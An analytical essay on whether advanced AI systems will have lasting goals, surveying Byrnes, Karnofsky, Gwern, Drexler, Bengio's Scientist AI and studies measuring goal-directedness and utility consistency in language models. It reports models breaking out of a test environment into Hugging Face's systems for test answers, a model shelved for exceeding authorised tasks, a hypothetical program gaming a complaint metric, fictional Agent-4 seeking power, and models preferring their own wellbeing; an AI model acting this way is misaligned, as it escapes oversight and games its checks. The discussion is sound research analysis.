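This matters because people who are kind or honest in text are usually not doing it to set up a later betrayal, so a model that reproduces their behaviour tends to reproduce niceness that lasts. Byrnes contrasts this with a learner that gets all its desires from reward. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream. It will queue only if it already likes ice cream, and watching him doesn't make it want to be patient.

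Byrnes divides a model's possible behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that ends when betrayal would benefit the model, and everything else, such as rudeness or incoherence. Training on human feedback reduces the third kind but can't separate the first two, so their ratio stays the same. Training on results rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects it to increase the share of the second kind. He cites reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more, but his proportions come from a schematic drawing, not from measurements. He allows that training tasks in which cheating doesn't work could reduce the damage. He worries more about a future kind of AI that learns by reinforcement without any imitation.

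In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen recalls telling an audience that a language model is a safe simulator of text and that a little further training would probably leave it safe. He now thinks he failed to consider what a model needs for useful superhuman ability. In his view, it must contain some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes, which he counts as goal-directedness. If so, imitation no longer guarantees safety once a system goes well beyond what people can do. But a system can have such knowledge without a lasting preference for one result, as Google Maps does.

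An AI that learns by imitation can also have goals. Suppose an AI learns to assist someone by imitating what that person does while pursuing goal X. If the person then switches to Y, the AI may well continue with X, because that is what it learned to copy. It might switch too if the demonstrations also taught it to copy how the person changes goals.

### Whether rewards produce goals or habits

Suppose a company trains a program to handle customer complaints and scores it at the end of each day by how many remain open. One version has learned the habits of apologising, looking up the order and refunding anything under $50. Another works out what would settle each complaint and does that. If all the training complaints are routine, the two versions score the same and training doesn't favour either. If many are unusual, the habits fail and the version that reasons about results scores higher.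 This is the basic case for expecting outcome-based training to produce systems that pursue outcomes. It gets stronger as tasks become longer and more varied, because no list of habits can cover them all.

However, the winning version may have a goal that covers only today's complaints. A third version might have the goal of keeping open complaints low at any time in the future, which would give it a reason to hide the complaint form from customers. If hiding the form makes no difference until tomorrow, both versions get the same score, so daily scores neither favour nor remove the longer-term goal. Monthly scores would favour it, unless the company noticed the missing form and marked the program down. Training on results therefore gives good support to agency in the task sense. How far it supports agency in the own-goal sense depends on how long a period the score covers and on what else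 happens to generalise.

Human goals are some evidence that training produces habits. One writer thinks people acquire goals largely through reinforcement, and gives writing an essay as an example. The writer kept going because the research was enjoyable and because it was a way to feel productive while putting off unpleasant chores. Small rewards during the work drove much of this behaviour, though from outside it looks like steady pursuit of a finished essay. A system formed this way might stop when the work became dull, even if the result still mattered. Bales makes the related point that we should expect a trained AI system to resemble a maximiser mainly in situations similar to its training.

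Shah's opinion has moved towards the agency premise for reasons of this kind. When he wrote his 2018 essay, he doubted that developers could reach general AI simply by applying deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward. He later gave this approach a better chance, and so thought it more likely that powerful AI systems will be goal-directed, but he added that it isn't clear that the approach leads to such systems. The reviewer he was answering, apparently Kosoy, thought it probably does, though not beyond reasonable doubt. In this exchange, facts about how people build AI had much more influence than the theorems.

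Some critics doubt that capability and coherence go together. In an online debate that began after the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, one sceptic argued that coherence requires self-knowledge while capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, so a mind with limited resources has to trade one against the other. In the sceptic's examples, people who want to become more capable earn money, befriend powerful people and take courses, while those who want to become more coherent go on long walks to reflect on what they want, take psychedelic mushrooms or try out different ways of living. Some people spend their whole lives seeking coherence and achieve little else. People and language models also both start by absorbing a tangle of habits from others, long before they can examine those habits.

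The best reply, which is close to Soares's argument about long tasks, was that a task can require coherence even from a mind that isn't coherent overall. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers is coherent for 20 minutes, whatever conflicts they have about the rest of their life. The sceptic largely accepted this, but noted that it doesn't show that the model will develop a single aim that outlasts the task, which many catastrophe scenarios require.

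Another participant argued that conflicting desires can produce the same behaviour as a single goal. Someone who keeps scrolling through social media at midnight, and regrets it, may decide to leave the phone outside the bedroom, so that one set of desires permanently overrides another. *AI 2027* describes a more alarming case, in which an AI called Agent-4 has a sprawling collection of drives and can't tell which are its real goals. It postpones the question and designs a successor to make the world safe for Agent-4, which means gathering resources and removing threats. The scenario is fiction, but it shows a gap in the sceptic's case, because power is useful even to an agent that hasn't decided what to use it for. Agent-4 still needs drives that persist from one task to the next, and the scenario doesn't resolve the sceptic's doubts about those.

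### Preferences about outcomes mixed with other preferences

Even if training produces lasting preferences, they need not all be about results. Byrnes uses "pure consequentialist" for an AI that cares only about how the future turns out, and thinks that much of the argument for catastrophe depends on assuming such an AI. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he lists this as one of three points on which he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. (He later softened his description of Yudkowsky's position after readers objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed that AI systems will care only about the distant future.)

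One of Byrnes's examples shows how much a small change in a preference can matter. Suppose an AI wants a certain person to have power at some distant date. Its best plan might be to lock the person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it over at the end. If the AI instead wants the person to keep power continuously, imprisoning them would violate that preference from the first day, and the AI would presumably let the person correct it. The second preference can be just as lasting as the first, but it doesn't give the AI the same reason to take control. An AI with such preferences could be an agent in the own-goal sense, satisfying the agency premise, without seeking power in the way step 3 of the standard argument predicts.

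The main objection is that preferences about outcomes will crowd out other kinds of preferences. A reader, apparently Gillen, argued that an AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants this too, because such a successor saves lives, while an AI that merely objects to committing murder *itself* has no similar reason to pass the objection on. The reader compared this to someone who is disgusted by picking up insects but is still happy to build a robot that does it for them.

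Another researcher answered that integrity isn't like disgust. If an employer asked someone who truly values honesty and loyalty to build a trustworthy successor, that person would try to build one, or at least admit that they weren't going to, rather than look for loopholes. The reader accepted that an AI with all these commitments would pass them on. But nobody knows how to instil such commitments so firmly that they survive as the AI becomes more intelligent, learns more and gains many more options. The researcher thought that developers could at least test for them, provided the AI wasn't already scheming to pass the tests.

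## Whether people will choose to build agents

Training might produce agents unintentionally, but companies, governments and individuals may also build them on purpose because they are useful. This argument for the agency premise relies on a forecast about what people want and what they can get, rather than on a theorem. Shah, who rejected the inference from intelligence to goals, finds much of it convincing. The dispute over it began with the claim that people could get nearly everything they want without agents.

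### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published his reasons for not recommending donations to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of AI. One was that the institute took for granted that a very powerful AI would be an agent. Karnofsky proposed a "tool" instead, modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver ask for another. The software doesn't choose what to display in order to maximise anything, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

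On this account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from what the program does with the result, so they can choose which kind to build. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its best answers with their scores. Practically all software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

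Karnofsky replied to several objections. He argued that a tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it and leave the decision to people, and that a tool that helps to improve AI can stop after a set number of rounds and hand over a new tool. Some people had also told him that anyone racing for power would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He replied that a programmer that reckless would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching agents. This may be a good answer for a donor, but it does not rebut the point about incentives.

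Yudkowsky replied that showing people a plan sounds simple but is hard to program. The code has to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, search far more plans than it can check one by one, and explain the result. The explanation may be the hardest part. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to check the claim. Its makers could score answers by how accurate the user's beliefs become, but a reader's example shows how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program accurately reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

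Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about software. Computers reallocate memory, cars change the fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. People notice the programs that require their approval and overlook the much larger amount of code that doesn't. Most code runs without approval because consulting a human is usually more trouble than it is worth. This argument has held up better than Karnofsky's default. If programmers can easily replace "carry out the action" with "display the action", they can just as easily change it back, so anyone with a good tool can turn it into an agent with little extra work.

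Karnofsky later partly changed his mind. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written in 2016 for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he explained that learning about reinforcement learning had made him think agents might be much easier and faster to build than tools. He had also been counting on people being able to see how a program reaches its answers, which deep learning made very hard. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought they were more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

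### Whether agents outperform tools

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents on two counts. The first is speed. Suppose a person checks every decision and takes up a share *h* of the total time, while the AI's part of the work becomes *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by this factor, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law:

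speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, an AI that does the rest ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI would only double its speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. A trading firm that keeps people in the loop while its rivals don't is at a serious disadvantage.

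People who work with a program may also stop improving its results. In "advanced chess", where each side is a human with a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square.

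Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. It would need roughly a thousand tests run at random temperatures to get within about a degree, but only ten if it could choose each temperature and halve the remaining range every time. In practice, AlphaGo reached professional level by training on records of human games, then surpassed every human by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always just answer questions, as a tool does. With enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should therefore match any tool, and beat it wherever acting does help.

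That last step compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but leaves out what each would cost and how far people could trust it. Many of the "actions" Gwern lists happen inside a computation, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing or which examples to train on. A program that picks ten melting tests works towards a single number and stops once it has it. If Gwern is right, competition favours general agents in the task sense, but a program can choose its own data without having preferences that last beyond the job.

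One researcher answered Gwern that agents and models without goals will specialise more than compete. He was told that few methods turn computing power into intelligence as well as prediction on a fixed body of data, so a large model without goals would supply most of the intelligence and agents would use it. Language-model agents fit this description fairly well. This isn't much comfort to someone who worries about agents, though, because people would still be running agents.

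*Tools want to become agents* makes a shorter argument about a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's means. The owner's most effective resource may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. This resembles Soares's point that an oracle's answer to a hard question may be to run a reasoner. The tool only recommends the plan, and the owner can reject it, but an owner with competitors would have a reason to accept.

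### Shah's list of reasons

Soon after his essay on coherence, Shah went through the other reasons for expecting people to build goal-directed systems. He answered each of them:

1. People have goals and will want machines that pursue them. Shah replied that this is really a reason for the person and the machine *together* to pursue the person's goals. The person could decide each morning what the machine should do, and the machine could plan for that day and no further. He didn't claim that this would be safe, because very powerful planning over a single day probably isn't.
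2. Pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways to exceed human performance. It lets a system find methods that nobody had thought of, like AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its games. Shah considered this a good argument but wanted researchers to look for alternatives. A system might reason as people do but for much longer, or stay uncertain about the goal and ask whenever its options differ a great deal.
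3. Reinforcement learning looked like the likeliest route past human ability, and its mathematics describes an agent that maximises reward for the rest of time. Shah replied that the systems of 2019 mostly repeated what had worked before. They also trained in episodes with a fixed end, which gave no reason to expect goals that reach further. To train a chief executive this way, one would have to run a company from start to finish many times over.
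4. The only generally intelligent agents we know, humans and perhaps some animals, pursue goals. Shah called this a sample of one, or a few if octopuses count. They all came from evolution, a blind search that engineers needn't copy.
5. Goals make a system predictable. Nobody can predict Magnus Carlsen's moves against a weak player, but anyone can predict that he will win. Shah found it odd to build something dangerous because that makes the catastrophe easier to foresee. He also thought that people who build a system usually know enough about it to make much better predictions than "it will reach its goal".

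Shah concluded that people would probably build goal-directed systems by default, because they can easily phrase what they want from AI as goals. He took this as a reason to look for other designs. His third answer is now somewhat weaker, as he later acknowledged when he gave deep reinforcement learning a better chance. Language models now learn most of what they know about running a company from text, before any training by reward, so developers don't need thousands of complete trial runs.

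One of Shah's alternatives was an assistant that learns by imitating a person and remains unsure what the person would do next. It would acquire the kinds of resources it had seen the person acquire, but would watch or ask before taking a new kind. So it would lack some of the instrumental goals that a person with the same aims would have. But Shah admitted that today's imitation methods don't work this way. They extrapolate somehow to new kinds of resources, and nobody knows whether the assistant would take such a resource, leave it alone or burn it.

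A commenter added three reasons to build agents, all related to trust. People might want an AI with fixed goals to protect them from manipulation or from the gradual corruption of their own values. A group could build an agent whose goals every member can verify, and cooperate through it more efficiently than by ordinary means. And someone might prefer an AI with explicit goals to one that takes orders from a distant stranger. These reasons deserve more attention than they have received because they favour AI with goals of its own, whereas the incentives on Shah's list mostly favour AI that follows instructions. An assistant that drops its aim whenever its user tells it to cannot protect a user whom someone else has manipulated.

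### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes the most detailed alternative to general agents. In it, many AI services each perform a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating a text, designing a part or predicting whether people would approve of something. The collection becomes general because some services develop new ones. When customers need something that no existing service provides, a development service designs, tests and delivers it. The collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, although no single service would perform every task.

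Drexler thinks the incentives to build a general agent are surprisingly weak. Companies and armies want results such as a self-driving car, a new spacecraft or a disarmed opponent, and they don't care whether the system that delivers them has aims of its own. Efficiency also favours specialists, because abilities that a task doesn't need use up resources. A bus, for example, is slower than a racing car because it is built to carry many passengers. The world Drexler describes still contains agents, but they are products that perform bounded jobs.

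Drexler also argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. One reader asked why someone couldn't simply connect a program that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both internet access. Another thought that services would suit productive businesses, but that a person who just wants more money would pay a great deal for an agent that earns it by any available means with hardly any supervision.

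Drexler concedes much of this. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people dream of doing so. But he disputes the order of events. If powerful services come first, people will be able to use them when they need to restrain an agent. So his proposal mainly affects when the agency premise becomes true and what the world looks like by then.

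In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo agrees that services may replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. When writing his critique, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote, and he finds it hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Many services would also need the same abilities, so merging them would be more efficient.

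### Whether many parts can be one agent

Even if advanced AI consists of services, the collection might behave like an agent. Ngo imagines a company where one AI gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on the work of either. The owners have no reason to keep the chief executive. Together, the two AIs would then form a system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps under the instruction to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others under discussion.

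Ngo also argues that combining services requires an "overseer" that understands the world broadly enough to decide which services to use for a new task. Unlike a translator, which is easy to train on short, separate jobs, an overseer has to follow complicated plans for as long as they last. If it developed goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

Drexler argued that a set of agents is not itself an agent. There is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one, and agents that compete or criticise each other may not reach an outcome that suits them all. A customer can play one service off against another, which is impossible with a single agent. Some services are also fixed functions, like a translator that turns one string of text into another, and these can't negotiate a conspiracy.

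These are good reasons not to assume that a collection will act as one agent, but they don't show that it won't. The people in a company disagree and compete, and few of them may care much about its profits. The company can still pursue profit for decades, because its owners and managers keep the work that serves profit and stop the work that doesn't. An AI system with many parts could likewise come close to agency in the own-goal sense if one part had a lasting objective and chose which work from the other parts to keep, while a single model that starts afresh with every request might not.

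When Drexler revisited his report after GPT-4's release, he thought its general picture had held up, but language models had surprised him. He had expected specialised systems, and now one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This considerably weakened his argument that general agents would be too complicated to build, although he didn't think it settled the matter. He now thought such agents were easier to build than before and likely to be developed, even though he still saw no good reason to prefer them. He also warned that a language model can play almost any character, including one that plans to conquer the world, and that a model playing that role is in effect a system with that plan.

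Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective, describes intelligence as a resource that people can organise, much as institutions organise large projects. Several teams propose plans, decision-makers choose among them, other units carry out limited pieces of work on a budget, and inspectors report problems. People reached the Moon this way, though nobody involved understood everything. AI systems could do all of this work except make the final choice, and rival systems could criticise each other's plans. The essay observes that systems with many components have already become dominant, and that commercial "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks. It accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would seek resources and try to preserve itself, but it treats building such a system as a design choice that high ability doesn't force.

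This answers the claim that general ability *requires* a single agent with lasting goals. As a forecast, it is open to Gwern's first argument, because every committee, critic and human decision in the structure takes time, and a less patient organisation could leave some of them out.

### Agents as mass products

Companies already sell agents. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, through any accounts its user connects. Meta has a competing agent called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA,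 October 2026).

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that laboratories are trying to make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. People already choose to build and use general agents in the task sense, so no one needs to argue that they might. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to mostly display its conclusions and leave the acting to people, but he was wrong about some of the industry's most prominent products.

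We can learn much less from the market about agency in the own-goal sense. Suppose a user asks an agent to watch flights to Lisbon and buy a ticket when the price falls below $300. The agent may work on this for weeks without further prompting. If the user cancels the trip, a good product stops looking. Customers would leave bad reviews, and might sue, if it bought the ticket anyway or hid the cancel button. So customers pay for persistence and initiative, but also for obedience when they change their minds, and they would punish an agent that openly pursued its own aims.

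Buyers can penalise an agent only for behaviour they notice, so an agent with a lasting preference that hardly ever affects its work would sell as well as one without it. Businesses also have a reason to give agents longer and vaguer assignments, such as "increase our sales this year", and to check on them less often. Such an assignment doesn't give the agent a goal of its own, but it lets the agent use money, contacts and access in ways that a flight search doesn't, and a misunderstanding can go further before anyone corrects it. Businesses therefore have an incentive to assign the large, open-ended tasks that make an agent dangerous even if it pursues only the goals it is given. The claim that incentives also produce lasting goals needs other support, such as evidence about the effects of training.

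### Scientist AI

Since the market favours agents, anyone who wants a powerful AI without agency will have to build it deliberately. Bengio and colleagues propose one such design, which they call a "Scientist AI". They call a system goal-directed to the extent that it is driven towards some outcome. The Scientist AI is supposed to have understanding without being driven in this way. Its answers should depend on what is probably true, not on what would happen if somebody read them.

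The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The inference machine doesn't bet on the best theory alone. It weighs the answer from each theory by how probable that theory is:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory, question)

One intended use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to change the settings of a power grid (the numbers here are invented). Under one theory of the grid, which has a probability of 0.9, the chance of a blackout is 0.1 per cent. Under another, which has a probability of 0.1, it is 20 per cent. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2 per cent. If the operators accept at most 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the change, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory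 would allow it.

A language model learns to write what people would write, including their lies, whereas the Scientist AI would learn to explain why people wrote what they did. For example, someone may have written "this pill cures baldness" because it does, or because they wanted to sell pills. The training objective has a single best solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the correct probabilities. They cite evidence that current systems tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

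A pure predictor could still influence the world. If it forecasts the winner of an election and people believe it, the forecast may change the result, and a system that learned to choose forecasts that come true would in effect be steering voters. To avoid this, the designers want to ask the Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world, so that the system can't earn a better score by changing the events it predicts.

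The 2025 paper is a research plan with no equations and no measurements of how well such a system would work. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

Whether the Scientist AI could compete with agents depends on the task. Gwern would object that a system that can't act can't choose what to learn from. Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilities are enough to design an experiment, because one can calculate which test would best distinguish the remaining theories. In the melting example, the best test is always at the midpoint, and a person can run it. This reply works for science, but not for a customer who wants a system to answer email for them. A guardrail doesn't have to compete with agents, but it has to understand an agent's plans well enough to judge them, and quickly enough that companies don't switch it off to save time.

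It may be harder to keep the system non-agentic once people use it. Suppose a company asks the system which of a thousand possible messages would most probably persuade a supplier to lower its prices. It sends the top one, reports the supplier's answer and asks again. The predictor never has a goal, but together with the few lines of code that send the messages, it forms an agent in the task sense. The designers propose having another copy of the Scientist AI check each output and withhold the harmful ones. That works as long as the people running the system want the check, but someone who wanted an agent badly enough could remove it.

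## Checking the premise against existing systems

A product can deserve the name "agent" without having the goals that the risk argument depends on. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user. Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers measure agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote both definitions and find no standard definition. They sort the existing measures under five properties: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. A system could score well on all five and still have no goals once its task ends.

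Anyone who checks the agency premise against a real system therefore has to say which sense of "agent" they are testing. Every system is an agent in the trivial sense, so that sense needs no test. To test for the task sense, a researcher can put an obstacle between the system and its target and see whether it finds a way round. To test for the own-goal sense, the researcher has to change or withdraw the instruction and see whether the system carries on. For example, if the airline's website goes down and the agent that watches for cheap flights to Lisbon tries another seller, it is steering towards its target. If the user cancels the trip and the agent keeps looking, it may have a target that no longer depends on the user, or it may have failed to understand the cancellation.

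### Comparing actions with the best policy

In the usual behavioural method, researchers choose a candidate goal, calculate the best policy for it, and measure how closely the system's actions match that policy. MacDermott and co-authors proposed in 2024 that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its actions by supposing that it is optimising for that goal. Their example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score, and a mouse that always takes the best turning gets the highest. The mouse can fail this test because the researchers choose the goal before they look at its behaviour, whereas a utility function written afterwards could be made to fit anything it did.

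The main error with this method is mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of goal pursuit. A hungry mouse that can't smell will wander just like a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. One can also mistake ability for goal pursuit, since a very capable system may score well on an easy task while using little of its ability.

### Correcting for ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring a model's abilities separately. (Shah is one of the authors.) They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources for a given goal, and calculate it like this:

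goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

Scores range from 0 for a model that does no better than chance to 1 for a model that makes full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are poor. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. A model that measures blocks a little inaccurately might average 16.8 cm at its best. If its towers actually average 16.2 cm, it scores (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

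The models in the experiment moved simulated blocks by typing commands. Each height reading had a typical error of 10 per cent, but a model could take any number of readings, and averaging four halves the error. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its mistakes. They then ran 10,000 simulations to work out how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully while building.

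In another task, the model received the heights and had to plan two towers as equal as possible, which requires considering many arrangements. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts interrupted the work. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even on tasks with no more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings. It went ahead without them and built a worse tower than it could have.

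Long conversations can make language models perform worse, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks and mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

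These results are evidence that the models have a degree of agency in the task sense. The shortfall may have another explanation, since developers also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and this training may lead a model to stop measuring early. The correction also assumes that a model tries harder on a small job than on a large one. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals that they had put in the prompt, so their scores are not evidence about any goals of a model's own. They also excluded models trained to reason at length, because those models kept making up the environment's replies, so the scores may not apply to the systems of late 2026.

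### Reading a model's internal activity

A model can take a bad step because its picture of the situation is wrong, but the step alone doesn't show whether that is the reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with readings of a model's internal activity. The only model studied, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was given a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

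The model made the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It always did so on open floors, but only 67 per cent of the time in full mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The researchers infer that the model responds to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. This check may be weaker than it looks, because a model that tended to move right would do better on some random grids and worse on others, so its average might hardly change when the grids were transformed.

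Changing the objects in the grid revealed more. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, with a useless key on one. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same layout without a key (71 against 76 per cent).

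Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict what each square of the grid contained from the model's internal activity. The best probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It found the rough positions of the model and the goal but few details of the walls. The researchers then calculated the best moves on these decoded maps. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise internal picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

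That conclusion needs some caution, because the decoded maps fit the model's behaviour less well overall than the real grids did. About 83 per cent of all moves were best on the decoded map, against 87 per cent on the real one. A wrong map will also make some mistakes look correct by chance. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions presumably also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

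The researchers also used probes to look for plans. A probe applied to the model's activity just before its first move predicted that move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model had done any reasoning, a probe could predict the first five moves 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about later steps, but it is less clear that the model uses this information. When the researchers altered the activity directly, the moves changed only if they altered every layer at once.

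Arghal and colleagues call their behavioural results initial evidence of goal-directedness, and describe the internal states as consistent with it. They argue that behavioural tests alone are not enough, partly because a system with bad goals could behave well whenever that served them. Their evidence supports agency in the task sense, for one fairly small model in one kind of puzzle. The prompt supplied the goal, and the only sign of any other target was that the model was drawn to the useless key. The researchers suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would be a habit from training, which is much less than a lasting preference about the world.

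### Two incidents in 2026

The models that Everitt and colleagues tested often did too little for their goal, but OpenAI has since reported the opposite problem. In July 2026, models that it was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, looking for test answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the solution. The incident is strong evidence for agency in the task sense, and a real case of the danger in Russell's cancer example, where a system pursues someone else's goal without limits. It is weak evidence for agency in the own-goal sense, because the goal of solving the test is enough to explain what the models did. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced their safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary products would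 go that far.

In September OpenAI shelved a model partly because it had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). A model might overstep because it pursues its assignment too single-mindedly, because it misjudges what its user has permitted, or because it is pursuing some other goal. Only the last would be agency in the own-goal sense. Testers could look for such agency by giving a model chances to overstep that don't help with its assignment. If the model consistently takes these chances, and always to the same end, single-mindedness about the assignment is no longer a good explanation.

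### Consistent preferences in large models

The best-known evidence for lasting preferences comes from asking models to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, in both orders and many times over. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation around it to allow for inconsistent answers:

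P(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average utility of 0, and σ is 0.5 for both, the model should choose *x* about 92 per cent of the time.

The claim that these preferences are consistent could have turned out false. If a model answered each question by tossing a coin, its preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent were circular. The utilities also predicted answers better as models got larger. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

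No developer would have chosen some of these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that present models resist such changes, but they conclude that value systems have already emerged in AI.

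If that is right, it supports the own-goal sense much more directly than any block puzzle does, since the preferences concern the state of the world and no user asked for them. Alternatively, the models may have learned to rank things without wanting any of them, just as a person who has read thousands of restaurant reviews can rank restaurants consistently without being hungry. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' preferences become more alike as the models grow, and suggest this is because the models learn from much the same text.

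Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, checked whether the rankings hold up when the options vary. They wrote seven versions of 100 of the original descriptions, each version better than the last in one respect. If a model prefers the fourth version to some other outcome, it should prefer the fifth to that outcome too. They had models compare each version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. On average across 16 model set-ups, a model's preference never fell as the versions improved in 59.5 per cent of cases. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same description, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time.

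Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, with reasoning switched off, the smallest model scored 25 per cent, the middle one 54 and the largest 41. Switching reasoning on raised all three scores. The models were most consistent about saving lives and species and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, perhaps because their training text contains conflicting views on those two topics.

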